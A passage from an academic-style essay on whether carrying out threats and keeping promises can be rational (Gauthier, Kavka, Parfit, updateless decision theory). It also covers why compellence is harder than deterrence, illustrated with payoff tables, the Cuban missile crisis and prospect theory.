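Gauthier accepts the same conclusion in a case where it sounds much stranger. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a rich man will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning the money is there or it isn't, and drinking can't change that, so Kavka thought drinking could not be rational. Gauthier thinks it is, because someone who forms the intention and drinks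 ends up far better off than someone who never formed it. He adds that most people would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube of toxin in their mouths if that would convince the donor. Deciding to drink gets the same million with less discomfort. But a person strapped to the couch does not choose to drink, and the two sides disagree about whether that choice can be rational.

In the second game, a long lane connects both farms to the public road. The neighbour's farm lies further along it, and the two have always maintained the shared stretch together. He now proposes to stop, reasoning that she will have to maintain it for herself anyway. She threatens to let it decay if he does. He would rather share the work than lose the lane, and she would rather do all the work than lose it. Her best outcome is for the threat to work, so that they go on sharing. If she has to decide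 whether to keep her word, her outcomes in the two games are as follows:

| | Harvest (promise) | Lane (threat) |
|---|---|---|
| She never committed herself | Harvests alone (worst) | Maintains the lane alone (second best) |
| She committed herself and keeps her word | Gets help and returns it (second best) | Lets the lane decay (worst) |
| She committed herself and breaks her word | Gets help and doesn't return it (best) | Maintains the lane alone (second best) |

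In both games she would do better at that point by breaking her word. Keeping the promise still leaves her better off than if she had never made it, but carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than if she had made no threat. The same is true of Alice. If Bob has left, paying him 65 leaves her with 15. If he has stayed, running the campaign leaves her with −10. She would have had 0 if she had made no promise or threat. By Gauthier's test, she should pay what she promised but drop the campaign.

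His account also implies that she can't sincerely make the threat, because a rational person can't intend to do what she knows she will have no sufficient reason to do.

### What Gauthier gave up

Gauthier argued in 1984 that if forming the intention to carry out a threat maximises expected utility when the threat is made, then acting on that intention is rational too. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, illustrates the calculation with Abigail, who is having an affair with Burt and wants a job he may apply for. She threatens to tell his wife about the affair if he applies. Telling would expose Abigail too, at a cost to her of about $300. Keeping him from applying is worth $1,000 to her, and the threat lowers the chance that he applies from 80 to 60 percent. The expected gain is 0.2 × $1,000, or $200, and the expected cost is 0.6 × $300, or $180. The threat is worth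 making, so on Gauthier's 1984 view she should tell Burt's wife if he applies.

But by then she would be paying $300 for nothing. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected that the 1984 calculation makes sense only if some prior arrangement guarantees that the threatener will carry out the threat. If Abigail had paid someone to tell Burt's wife, she would have had only one decision to make, and comparing $200 with $180 would have settled it. Without such an arrangement, she must decide again after he applies.

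Gauthier came to think that someone deciding whether to carry out a failed threat should take account of what she has learned. She made the threat because she believed it was her best course, and its failure shows that it was not. This is true even if she thought the threat would probably fail. The farmer whose neighbour has helped her does not learn that her promise was a mistake, because it got her the help she wanted.

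### When the promise turns out badly

This reasoning also rules out some promises, as Gauthier shows by adding chance to the harvest. After the neighbour has helped, luck determines how much the farmer will have left if she returns the help. The probability of good luck is 0.8:

| | Neighbour | Farmer |
|---|---:|---:|
| He doesn't help | 9 | 5 |
| He helps, she has good luck and returns the help | 10 | 8 |
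| He helps, she has bad luck and returns the help | 10 | 0 |
| He helps and she doesn't return the help | 0 | 10 |

If she promises to help whatever happens and keeps her word, she can expect (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 0), or 6.4. That is more than the 5 she gets without his help, so the promise looks worth making. But if she is unlucky, keeping it leaves her with 0, which is less than 5, so by Gauthier's test she should break it.

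The only promise she can sincerely make is therefore to help if she is lucky. The neighbour would reject it, because it gives him 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 8, and he can get 9 by keeping to himself. He would accept only the unconditional promise, which gives him 10 for certain. So she ends up with 5 instead of an expected 6.4.

The example suggests that the relevant distinction is between commitments that a person might have to keep at a net loss and commitments that always leave her better off. This does not exactly match the distinction between threats and promises. Finkelstein draws this conclusion and treats a threat as a kind of risky promise. Most threats are of the first kind because a person has to carry them out only when they have failed.

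### Threats as part of a policy

Gauthier could have returned to his 1984 view, on which it is rational to keep an unconditional promise, but that view also makes it rational to carry out any failed threat that had good enough odds of working. Instead he widened the comparison to cover whole policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating on one occasion may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. On Gauthier's account, it is still rational to retaliate if the firm is better off than if it had never had the policy.

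Suppose Alice faces ten rivals like Bob, one after another, and none of them hears what happened to the others. Nine leave and one stays. Running the campaign against the one who stays reduces her total from 720 to 710. The threat against that rival fails Gauthier's test if it is judged alone, since she would have been better off not making it, but it passes if it is judged as part of her policy of making threats, since without the policy she would have had 0.

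The repair still excludes what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if she had to carry them out. Suppose Alice would lose 1,000 instead of 10 by running the campaign, and each rival has a 95 percent chance of giving in. Each threat is then worth (0.95 × 80) − (0.05 × 1,000), or 26 on average, so making ten of them looks worthwhile. But if even one rival stays, carrying out the threat leaves her with at most 720 − 1,000, or −280. She would have done better with no policy, so she can't rationally carry out the threat, and therefore can't sincerely make it. Gauthier conceded that this might leave a person unable to make the one threat that would have saved her.

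According to Finkelstein, he later gave up the appeal to policy as well, because of an objection by the philosopher Joe Mintoff. If the first threat fails, the policy has not yet produced any benefits, and the agent can point only to future ones that may never come. Someone who foresees this has no good reason to start the policy.

Finkelstein's own proposal is to count an increased chance of success as a benefit in itself, even after the attempt has failed. Abigail's threat raised her chance of stopping Burt by 20 percentage points. Finkelstein compares the value of that increase, $200, with the full $300 that telling his wife would cost, and concludes that Abigail should not make the threat. If telling cost $150, she should make it and, if necessary, carry it out. This rule permits fewer threats than Gauthier's 1984 rule because it doesn't discount the cost by the chance of avoiding it.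 It would let Alice threaten Bob if his chance of giving in were above one in eight, instead of one in nine, and it would rule out the campaign that costs her 1,000.

In support, Finkelstein cites court decisions that compensate people for a lost chance of recovery. These show that a chance can be worth something, but it is less clear that having had one gives Abigail a reason to carry out her threat after it has failed. Still, the farmer who returns her neighbour's help is also giving something up for a benefit she would keep anyway, so anyone who accepts Gauthier's argument about the harvest will find it hard to object. Finkelstein also notes that someone who finds it absurd to carry out a failed threat may conclude from the comparison that the farmer never had a reason to return the help.

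### Judging the intention and the act separately

Defenders of the orthodox view can accept that intending something irrational is sometimes beneficial. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, holds that it may be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior". He agrees here with Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Gauthier had argued that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replies that forming the intention and retaliating later are separate acts, so the first can be right even if the second is wrong.

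Lewis also thought the problem arises less often than philosophers suppose. It disappears if a bluff would work, if retaliation is automatic, if uncertainty about what might happen deters the enemy, or if retaliation would serve some further purpose. He thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, adds that the policy does not even require the acts. Its benefits come from the intention, and the acts are at most an unwelcome side effect. His main example, Your Fatal Threat, concerns the target of a threat. Two people who can read each other's intentions are alone on a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to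 blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational for the target to acquire the disposition, but that it would plainly be irrational to act on it now and die rather than hand over a coconut.

Gauthier once accepted that the target should refuse, but later held that people need not stick to a disposition they know has made their lives go worse. Parfit then changed the example so that the disposition had earlier saved the target's life. Because the disposition has still done him good on balance, Gauthier's revised rule implies that he should keep the coconut and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

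Parfit aimed this example at an earlier version of Gauthier's theory, but it is also a problem for the appeal to policy. A person whose policy of making threats had once saved her life could carry out even an apocalyptic threat and still be better off than if she had never had the policy. On that view, her past gains would justify a disaster she could avoid by doing nothing.

Gauthier could avoid this objection by saying that people should act on a disposition only while having it still benefits them. That would save the man on the island, but Parfit points out that it would also release people from their promises. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer while she is negotiating with her neighbour, but once he has helped her, she would do better to lose the trait long enough to break her word.

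Gauthier also defends his theory by arguing that people do better if they believe it, since the belief lets them make sincere commitments. Parfit replies that a useful belief can be false. A demon might reward people for believing that acts are rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie, but the belief would still be false.

### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, turns Parfit's point about timing into a general objection, which he calls the reversion problem. Before the neighbour helps, the farmer benefits most from intending to return the help, but afterwards she benefits most from intending not to. Her aim has stayed the same, so the reasoning that supported adopting the first intention now supports replacing it. The neighbour can foresee this and won't help. MacIntosh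 concludes that both of Gauthier's theories end up recommending the same acts as the orthodox view, and justify neither threats nor promises.

MacIntosh also doubts that Gauthier had good grounds for treating threats and promises differently. His example is the leader of a superpower who wants to minimise harm and can't bluff. If she threatens retaliation, the enemy probably won't attack, but if it does, she must retaliate and add pointless deaths to those it has caused. Gauthier's 1994 theory forbids the threat, which spares her that unlikely disaster but exposes her to an attack she could probably have prevented. MacIntosh asks why, if she finds it unimaginable to retaliate against her own interests, it is any easier to imagine the farmer returning help against hers. The farmer is still better off for having promised, but she too gives up something she could have had.

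MacIntosh also argues that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. The leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. She ought to do this because it would make an attack less likely, but she also ought not to because it would give her an intention that the theory forbids. This is a problem only for people who think it is irrational to bring about an irrational intention. Lewis does not, so he can advise her to be brainwashed and still call the retaliation irrational.

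In MacIntosh's own theory, she must change from wanting as little harm as possible to wanting that except where she had to threaten harm to prevent more of it. Adopting the new desire serves the old one, and retaliating then serves the new one, so she never acts against the desires she has at the time. She has no reason to change back, since that would frustrate her new desire. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person's desires would change this way automatically, much as people revise their beliefs when they see new evidence.

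This solves the reversion problem, but by changing the payoffs, as anger does in Dufwenberg and colleagues' model. If Alice has come to want the campaign for its own sake, she no longer loses 10 for nothing. Lewis had already considered implanting such a desire. He thought that if it doesn't fit with the rest of what a person wants, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies that one desire without serving the person's desires as a whole.

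### Choosing the best policy in advance

Some decision theorists have returned to a position close to Gauthier's from 1984. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that would have been best given what it believed before it learned how things turned out. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, reaches similar results through different reasoning. If Bob predicts Alice's act by working out how she makes decisions, his prediction and her later act both depend on the same decision procedure. Under this theory, she should therefore choose as though her choice determined both.

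In a common test case, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he pays you $10,000, provided he predicted that you would give him $100 after tails. It lands tails, and he asks for the $100. Paying gains you nothing now, but an updateless agent pays because a policy of paying was worth (0.5 × 10,000) − (0.5 × 100), or $4,950, before the toss.

In Gauthier's chance example, the same agent would return the neighbour's help even after bad luck, because that policy was worth 6.4 and any other would have left her with 5. She would also carry out a failed threat if the odds had been good enough, including the campaign that costs 1,000 if each rival had a 95 percent chance of giving in. Gauthier rejected this because she would be persisting in a course she can see is leading her to disaster. A defender would reply that she could not have had such good odds if she had been unwilling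 to carry out the threat. They disagree about whether gains in cases that might have happened, but didn't, can give someone a reason to accept a loss now.

This approach applies the same rule for keeping commitments to threats and promises, which removes Gauthier's asymmetry between them. If the policy was the best one in advance, one should keep one's word even when doing so leaves one worse off than never having given it.

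Threats still have a cost advantage over promises. Suppose Bob has a 90 percent chance of believing a sincere threat or promise and leaving. A policy of threatening him and carrying out the threat if he stays is worth (0.9 × 80) − (0.1 × 10), or 71, so bluffing would be better only if it had more than an 89 percent chance of working. A policy of promising him 65 and paying it if he leaves is worth 0.9 × 15, or 13.5, so a false promise would be better if it had even a 17 percent chance of working.

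Alice thus has a reason to carry out her threats even if Bob believes bluffs almost as often as sincere threats, but she has a reason to keep her promises only if he sees through most of the false ones. The campaign's low cost explains only part of this difference. Even if the campaign cost her 65, the same as the payment, bluffing would be the better policy only if it had at least about an 82 percent chance of working, because a policy of carrying out her threats would mean paying for the campaign only one time in ten.

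These figures apply only if Bob's behaviour is fixed, but he can choose a policy too. If Alice knows that he refuses threats, a policy of threatening him leaves her worse off, so he may do best to refuse threats as a rule. He has no similar reason to turn down a promise that would leave him better off. Gauthier suggested in 1994 that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people, and that this might be what distinguishes them from promises.

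## Why forcing an action is harder than preventing one

Alice and Bob face the same payoffs whether she wants to keep him out of the market or drive him out. Most writers on coercion still think compellence is harder, largely for reasons Schelling gave in "The Art of Commitment".

He compared the difference to the one between statics and dynamics. Someone who wants to deter can arrange the consequences in advance and wait. Someone who wants to compel usually has to start something and be able to stop it if the target gives way. This creates several problems, which can make the threat harder to believe, give the target more to lose by complying, or leave him unsure what he is supposed to do.

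### Who has to move first

A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat and doesn't have to do anything more. Anyone who comes along has to choose whether to stop or hit him. Another driver who wants him to move can threaten to ram him, but he knows she can brake, so the decision to collide is still hers. To leave that decision to him, she has to be going too fast to stop while he still has time to move.

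Whether she can make him the only one able to prevent the crash depends on how long she needs to stop and how long he needs to pull away. If she needs five seconds and he needs three, there are two seconds in which only he can prevent it. If she needs three seconds and he needs five, she can still brake whenever he can still get away, so he may as well wait for her to do it.

In a conflict that both sides want to avoid, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last chance to prevent it. Schelling called this the "last clear chance", borrowing a legal term. The law holds responsible whichever party could still have prevented an accident when the other no longer could. When the Greek commander Xenophon expected an attack, he placed his men with an impassable ravine behind them, so that the enemy could see they would have to fight. When he had to take a hill himself,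 he left its defenders a way to escape.

This problem lowers credibility. The parked driver understands the demand and could easily meet it, but he doubts that she will go through with the crash. The problem matters most when people can commit themselves only by what they physically do. Alice can leave her deposit with a third party on the same terms whether she wants to keep Bob out or make him leave, and he has as much reason to believe her either way. Schelling thought such arrangements were available on highways, in bureaucracies and in domestic politics, but seldom between states. Without them, a government may have to create a risk of disaster, as the driver does in his story of the armed hitchhiker.

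### Punishing until the target acts

A deterrent threat is a threat to punish the target if he acts. Compelling him to act often requires punishing him until he does, because starting the punishment may be the only way for the threatener to commit to it.

This rules out many punishments that would work well for deterrence. A tripwire can set off a bomb out of proportion to what it protects, since the bomb never goes off if the threat works. But if someone threatens to throw a large bomb unless people leave, they may not believe her until she throws it, and then it is too late to leave. Schelling illustrates this with a scene from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is. The mate laughs, because a dead man can't tell them and the captive knows it. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers,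 Biddle similarly points out that once kidnappers have killed a hostage, the other side has no reason to concede anything.

Threateners therefore often prefer harm that builds up slowly. A landlord who wants a tenant to go can cut off the water and electricity instead of throwing him out. In June 1945 French forces occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army, which depended on American supplies, would get no more until it left. The French had no attack to resist, and they withdrew.

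But the threatener has to keep up slow pressure for as long as it takes. Suppose Alice's campaign runs for ten months and costs her 1 a month and Bob 10 a month, for the same totals as before, 10 and 100. If she has bound herself to continue until he leaves or the ten months are up, he does best to leave at once. But if he holds out for four months, he has already lost 40 that he can't recover, and leaving would save him only the remaining 60, which is no more than the business is worth.

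If she is free to stop, her threat won't work. Bob won't leave in the last six months, so running the campaign then would waste her money. He can therefore expect at most four months of it, which would cost him 40. He would rather bear that than lose 60 by leaving, so she has no reason to begin.

The need to keep going lowers credibility because the target has to believe that the threatener can hold out longer than he can. The threatener may also have suffered losses by the time a compellent threat works. If Bob is slow to believe Alice and leaves after three months, she has already spent 3. Schelling noted that the pressure may also exhaust the target until he has nothing left to lose.

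### Deadlines

A demand to leave needs a deadline, unlike a demand to stay out, because otherwise Bob can always plan to leave tomorrow. Schelling described a compellent action without a deadline as a posture, or "a ceremony with no consequences".

The deadline can be too short or too long. Suppose Bob needs three months to close his business and Alice gives him one. He will still be in the market when the month is up, so he can expect the campaign whatever he decides and has no reason to leave. If she gives him a year, he can carry on for nine months before he has to start closing, and by then she may have changed her mind or run out of money.

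A threatener therefore has to match how long she can keep up the pressure to how long the target needs to comply. Schelling's examples of a mismatch are a threat to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month, and a six-week bombing campaign that is to end when the Vietcong have been quiet for six months.

If the target can't do what the threatener really wants in time, she may have to demand something he can do quickly and use that to enforce the rest. When the British air force bombed the villages of Arab tribes to stop their raids, its terms included a fine and hostages. Holding hostages gave the British a way to enforce the agreement later without bombing again.

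Governments can also be slower to comply than individuals. A person only has to change his mind, but a government may have to change who holds authority, as Japan's did before it surrendered in 1945. Schelling considered Hitler impossible to coerce. Some of his generals could have been coerced, but they failed to take power from him.

A distant deadline, or none at all, makes a threat less credible because it postpones the day when the threatener has to act. A short deadline makes complying harder because the target has to rush, and may make it impossible.

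### Saying how much is enough

An order to go back is less clear than an order to stop, because a soldier told to go back also needs to know how far. Deterrence often avoids this problem because the preparations for it include a tripwire that shows where the line is. It was clear what the Western garrison in West Berlin was there to resist. If the garrison had advanced into East Berlin to make the Soviet and East German forces give way, those forces would have had no obvious place to stop retreating.

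The choice of punishment can make the demand more or less clear. If the Soviet Union wanted an American airline to stop flying to Berlin, it could harass the airline's planes in the Berlin air corridor or on their polar routes. Harassment in the corridor would suggest that the dispute was only about the Berlin flights. If the harassment took place on the polar routes, the airline would have to rely on Moscow to say what it wanted, and might expect further demands.

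Sometimes the threatener doesn't know exactly which action to demand. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, Schelling suspected that Washington did not know how much control the North had over the Vietcong, or which kinds of help mattered most to them. A threatener in this position may demand a result and leave the method to the target, like an extortionist who wants money and doesn't care where it comes from. But results are harder to judge than actions. A government under pressure to reduce corruption may try and fail, or corruption may fall for reasons unrelated to the threat.

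All this blurs the demand, and a blurred demand weakens the threat even if nobody doubts that the threatener will punish defiance. An even chance of the campaign after he leaves is enough to make Bob stay, and he may well expect one if he can't tell what Alice would count as leaving. (A target may also fear punishment after full compliance, which Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues is often why coercion fails.)

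Deterrent threats have a version of the same problem. A child forbidden to go in the water may sit on the bank with his feet in it, then stand up, then wade. At each step he can argue that little has changed. Schelling called these "salami tactics" and compared them to small violations of a truce that grow until the commitment against them has worn away. But the parent can often remove the doubt by drawing a line the child has not yet crossed, whereas an order to "go back" still requires someone to decide where the child should end up.

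### Giving in where others can see

A target that obeys a deterrent threat can say it never meant to act. China did not have to admit that American threats kept it from attacking Taiwan, and the Soviet Union could maintain that it had never wanted to conquer Western Europe. These denials may even have been true. But if a government withdraws its troops a week after receiving an ultimatum, few people will believe it was about to do so anyway. The political scientist Robert Art, whom Biddle quotes, calls this "overt submission".

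The two kinds of threat are also hard to compare, because observers can see when compellence succeeds but can't be sure when deterrence has. Biddle cites Alexander Downes's estimate that compellence works about 35 percent of the time, but there is no equally direct way to count the attacks that deterrence has prevented.

Complying with a demand is harder when others can see it as submission. Schelling noted that the United States could have abandoned its base at Guantanamo without embarrassment if an earthquake had cut off the water, but not if Castro had turned it off, because everyone would have seen the United States give in to him. Secretary of State Dulles used to say that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, but could not accept being forced to evacuate it. The Americans would have been glad to be rid of the island, but Chinese pressure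 made them more determined to keep it.

Suppose Bob would lose 50 in reputation if people saw him leave because of Alice's campaign. Leaving would then give him −50 and staying −40, so he would stay, even though the damage from the campaign is well above the 60 his business is worth.

Alice could threaten more, but that may add to the humiliation. Let X be the damage she threatens, and suppose that giving in costs Bob a fraction h of X in humiliation. He leaves only if

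60 − X < −hX, which means X > 60/(1 − h).

If h is 0.5, she has to threaten more than 120. If h is 1 or more, no threat will work, because every increase in the damage adds at least as much to the humiliation.

Survey experiments in *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) suggest that coercion can strengthen a target's resolve in this way. Americans read about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. In the control group, 40 percent were willing to use military force to back the American claims, compared with 64 percent of those who read about an attack that killed an American.

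An attack might also have changed what people thought of China's intentions, so Dafoe and colleagues compared two further scenarios in which the planes flew dangerously close. As if by chance, the planes just missed each other in one scenario and collided in the other, killing the American pilot. The two groups held similar views of China's intentions and strength, but those who read about the collision favoured a stronger response. A third scenario, in which a pilot died in a storm on a routine patrol, did not increase people's resolve. This counts against the explanation that they simply wanted to make up for a loss.

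The respondents gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the pilot after the attack or the collision. The evidence that they also cared more about America's reputation was weaker. These reactions came from citizens reading about a death, so they show that coercion can provoke resistance, but not how often it provokes a government. The experiments also didn't compare deterrent with compellent threats. A deterrent threat can cause offence too, but it usually makes giving in easier to hide.

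*Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) later included this reaction in a formal bargaining model, in which the signals a challenger sends to show its resolve also increase the target's resolve.

A threatener can pay the target to offset the humiliation. If Bob values the reputation he would lose by leaving at 50, any payment above 10 would make him prefer leaving to the campaign. Downes thinks powerful states often offer too little because they underestimate how much the target cares about its reputation.

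Another remedy is to make the demand privately or leave it vague. Newspapers criticised President Johnson in 1965 for not explaining what he wanted from North Vietnam. Schelling replied that if every journalist had known exactly what Johnson was demanding, North Vietnam could not have complied without everyone noticing. A vague demand makes it easier for the target to give in gracefully, but it also makes it harder for the target to work out what it has to do.

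### The blockade of Cuba

Schelling described an ideal compellent action that avoids most of these problems. It does little harm if the target complies promptly and great harm if he doesn't, and it allows him enough time. The threatener can't call it off, but it stops automatically when he complies, and he knows all this. He ranked other actions by how far they fall short:

| Can the threatener call it off before the target complies? | Does compliance stop it? | What the target may hope or fear |
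|---|---|---|
| No | Yes, automatically | Only complying will help |
| Yes | Yes, automatically | She may lose her nerve first |
| No | Only if she then agrees to stop | She may add new demands |
| Yes | Only if she chooses to stop | She may stop without getting anything, or continue after getting what she asked for |

He found few international examples of the ideal. The American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 was his main example of how a government can get closer to it.

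The Cuban missile crisis began with a failure of deterrence. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against installing weapons in Cuba, but the threat was either unclear or not credible enough, and American spy planes found missile sites there. The missiles could stay in place while President Kennedy decided what to do. He couldn't count on words alone, and an attack on the island would have been sudden and hard to reverse.

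On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. It could not by itself remove the missiles, but it put American warships in the path of Soviet freighters. The navy could wait there, while the Soviet government had about two days to decide whether its ships should risk a collision. The Americans were physically able to let the freighters through, but Kennedy had made that almost impossible politically. The blockade left Moscow a choice only because it could reach its ships by radio and call them back.

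The blockade dealt with the other problems too. It did little damage in its first days, so both sides could bear it for a while. Washington knew what it wanted, the Soviet Union could remove the missiles quickly, and the Americans could check that it had. Because the United States applied pressure around Cuba, both governments could treat the dispute as a Caribbean one. Schelling thought blockading Vladivostok instead would have made it less clear where American demands ended.

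The Soviet Union could not pretend that it had been about to remove the missiles anyway. Schelling thought a visible retreat suited Kennedy, who probably wanted it to discourage further ventures. Moscow found turning the freighters around embarrassing but acceptable.

The encounter at sea was less dramatic than American officials later claimed. On 24 October Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other side had blinked. The National Security Archive's *The "Eyeball to Eyeball" Myth* (2008) reports that the ships carrying missiles were already heading home, at least 500 nautical miles away. This fits Schelling's account, since the blockade was meant to let Moscow decide before the ships met. But waiting at the line was more dangerous than his comparison with static deterrence suggests, because American ships dropped signalling depth charges to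 harass Soviet submarines, each of which carried a nuclear torpedo.

The blockade also combined two demands. The first, that no more missiles cross the line, was deterrence, and Soviet ships complied within days. The second, that the Soviet Union remove the missiles already in Cuba, still required compellence because the blockade did not affect them. The Soviet Union agreed to remove them after the United States threatened more violent action, but also after it pledged publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw its missiles from Turkey. In 1966, Schelling could report only that many people suspected a bargain over Turkey. The case is therefore good evidence that a compellent threat can have some of the advantages of deterrence, but weaker evidence that the threat was enough on its own.

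### Where the contrast breaks down

Schelling warned that the contrast between passive deterrence and active compellence "should not be pressed too far". A government that fails to convince an enemy in advance that it will resist may have to fight to show that an invasion will do the enemy more harm than good. This is still deterrence if the aim is to persuade the enemy not to continue, but the defender has to act and suffer losses just as a compeller would. Fighting can deter only an action that takes time, because if the enemy can complete the action all at once, the defender has no chance to persuade it to stop.

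Not every compellent threat has all of these problems. If a government tells another to stop flying spy planes over its territory, the demand clearly means no flights at all.

In a war, the difference between forcing an action and preventing one can disappear. Once armies are fighting over territory, the side that first held it and the side that wants it may use much the same methods. The original owner may still have one advantage, because the old border gives its demands an obvious limit.

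### Loss aversion

Schaub (2004), in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory*, points out that standard expected utility theory gives no general reason for compellence to be harder. Under that theory, it is harder only if outside factors consistently favour deterrence, such as Schelling's differences in timing and initiative. Schaub uses prospect theory to offer a reason that would apply even without such factors. In this psychological account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point.

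The relevant part of the theory is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The textbook chapter *Loss aversion* gives the example of a loss that feels twice as strong as an equal gain. It also describes an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues in which people wanted significantly more money to give up a mug than others would pay to get one. *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (Jervis 1992) applied the idea to the study of politics.

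Suppose Bob feels losses twice as strongly as gains, and feels each gain and loss separately. If he is still outside the market, entering would bring him a gain of 60 and a loss of X from the campaign. Alice deters him if

60 − 2X < 0, which means X > 30.

If he is already selling, the 60 is something he has. Leaving feels like −120 and staying feels like −2X, so she compels him if

−2X < −120, which means X > 60.

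The same assumptions affect promises. Before Bob enters, a payment above 60 beats the gain he would be giving up. Once he is in the market, the payment has to make up for a loss that feels like 120:

| | Keep Bob from entering | Make Bob leave |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Damage needed for a threat to work** | above 30 | above 60 |
| **Payment needed for a promise to work** | above 60 | above 120 |

Without loss aversion, all four figures would be 60. With it, Alice could pay Bob 65 to stay out, but the same offer would not get him to leave once he was in. An offer large enough to make him leave would exceed the 80 that his departure is worth to her. If targets think this way, loss aversion weakens the case for Slantchev's view that promises suit compellence.

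Loss aversion makes complying with a compellent demand feel worse. In this simple version, it also doubles the pain of the campaign, so Alice needs the same threat to make Bob leave as she would without it. The gap between deterrence and compellence therefore comes entirely from deterrence being easier. Schaub concludes from experimental findings that deterrence takes less effort than expected and compellence takes more. He also finds that the relative effort falls as the stakes and the threatened punishment grow, substantially for deterrence and slightly for compellence. In the simple version, the relative effort stays the same. Deterring a gain of 600 would take a punishment above 300, which is half the gain, as before.

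Another part of prospect theory can explain why compellence might take extra effort. People become less sensitive to each further loss as losses grow, so they may gamble to avoid a certain one. Suppose Bob is sure to lose 60 if he leaves, but if he stays, he loses 100 only if Alice runs the campaign. If losing 100 feels only one and a half times as bad to him as losing 60, the chance that she runs it must be above 67 percent to make him leave. It would only have to be above 60 percent if losses felt bad in proportion to their size.

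The argument relies on Bob feeling the profits and the damage separately, and he may not. If he treats the campaign as a business expense and looks only at the net result, entering is worth 60 − X to him, so Alice must threaten more than 60 to deter him, as much as she would need to compel him. Experiments with mugs also don't establish how a cabinet or a board of directors will weigh a loss, since its members may disagree and may not bear the loss themselves.

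The most serious difficulty is identifying the reference point. If Bob has spent a year preparing to enter the market, he may already think of it as his, and giving it up in response to Alice's deterrent threat would feel like a loss. If he entered only last week, he may not yet feel that he has anything to lose by leaving. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* builds prospect theory into a formal model of bargaining and examines four reference points that a party to a dispute might plausibly use.

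States often disagree about the reference point too. The Japan Times (2015) argued that coercive diplomacy was more complicated with China than it had been with the Soviet Union after 1962, partly because East Asia had no agreed territorial status quo. Most people will risk more to defend what they consider theirs than to gain something new. An agreed border therefore helps the side making a deterrent threat, because only that side is defending what it has. When two governments claim the same island, each can believe it is defending its own territory from the other.

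In standard bargaining models, fighting is wasteful, so two sides that know each other's strength and can keep agreements should always find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In Maresca's model (*Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, 2025), conflicting reference points combined with loss aversion and the other biases of prospect theory can mean that no such settlement exists.

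## Why a compellent threat needs a believable promise to stop

A target gains by complying only if compliance is safe. Every threat that works therefore contains an assurance, a promise that a target who complies will not face punishment or further demands. In the original example, Alice can give part of this assurance without effort, because running the campaign after Bob has left would only waste her money. She would find it harder to assure him that she won't threaten him again over something else. If the campaign made her a profit, he would also have reason to suspect that she would run it even after he left.

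### A threat that fails on its own

The game that Schelling used to show how threats and promises combine also shows how much can depend on the assurance. Column chooses I or II, and Row, who wants II, then responds with i or ii. With Schelling's payoffs, Row's possible commitments lead to these results:

| Row's commitment | Column gets from I | Column gets from II | Column chooses | Row gets |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
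| None | 5 | 0 | I | 2 |
| Threat only (answer I with ii) | 1 | 0 | I | 1 |
| Promise only (answer II with i) | 5 | 4 | I | 2 |
| Threat and promise | 1 | 4 | II | 4 |

The threat alone leaves Row worse off than silence, because she has to carry it out although it has achieved nothing. (Schelling's text gives Row 5 for the threat and promise together, but his matrix gives 4, as does his remark that the promise costs Row one unit.)

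Column doesn't have to be certain of either commitment. Let t be the chance, in his estimation, that Row will carry out the threat, and a the chance that she will keep the promise. Choosing I is worth 5 − 4t to him and choosing II is worth 4a, so he complies if

4a > 5 − 4t, which means t + a > 1.25.

If a is 0.2, no threat will persuade him, even one he is sure Row will carry out. Since t and a count equally, any measure that raised t by 0.1 but lowered a by 0.2 would leave Row worse off.

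Schelling gives the example of a government trying to get spies or conspirators to reveal themselves. It can threaten to hunt them relentlessly, but they will stay hidden unless it also promises immunity to those who come forward.

### When the target can test the assurance

Deterrent and compellent threats both need assurances, but a deterrent threat gives the target more opportunity to see whether the assurance is true. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Alice is hostile, meaning that each month there is a 10 percent chance she will start the campaign whatever he does. If she leaves him alone for the year he needs to prepare his entry into the market, his estimate of the chance that she is hostile falls to 22 percent. After a second quiet year, it would fall to 7 percent.

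Now suppose he is already selling, and Alice has begun the campaign to make him leave. She would run it whether she was hostile or meant to stop as soon as he left. He can't tell which until he has given up his business, and, as before, an even chance of further punishment is enough to make him stay.

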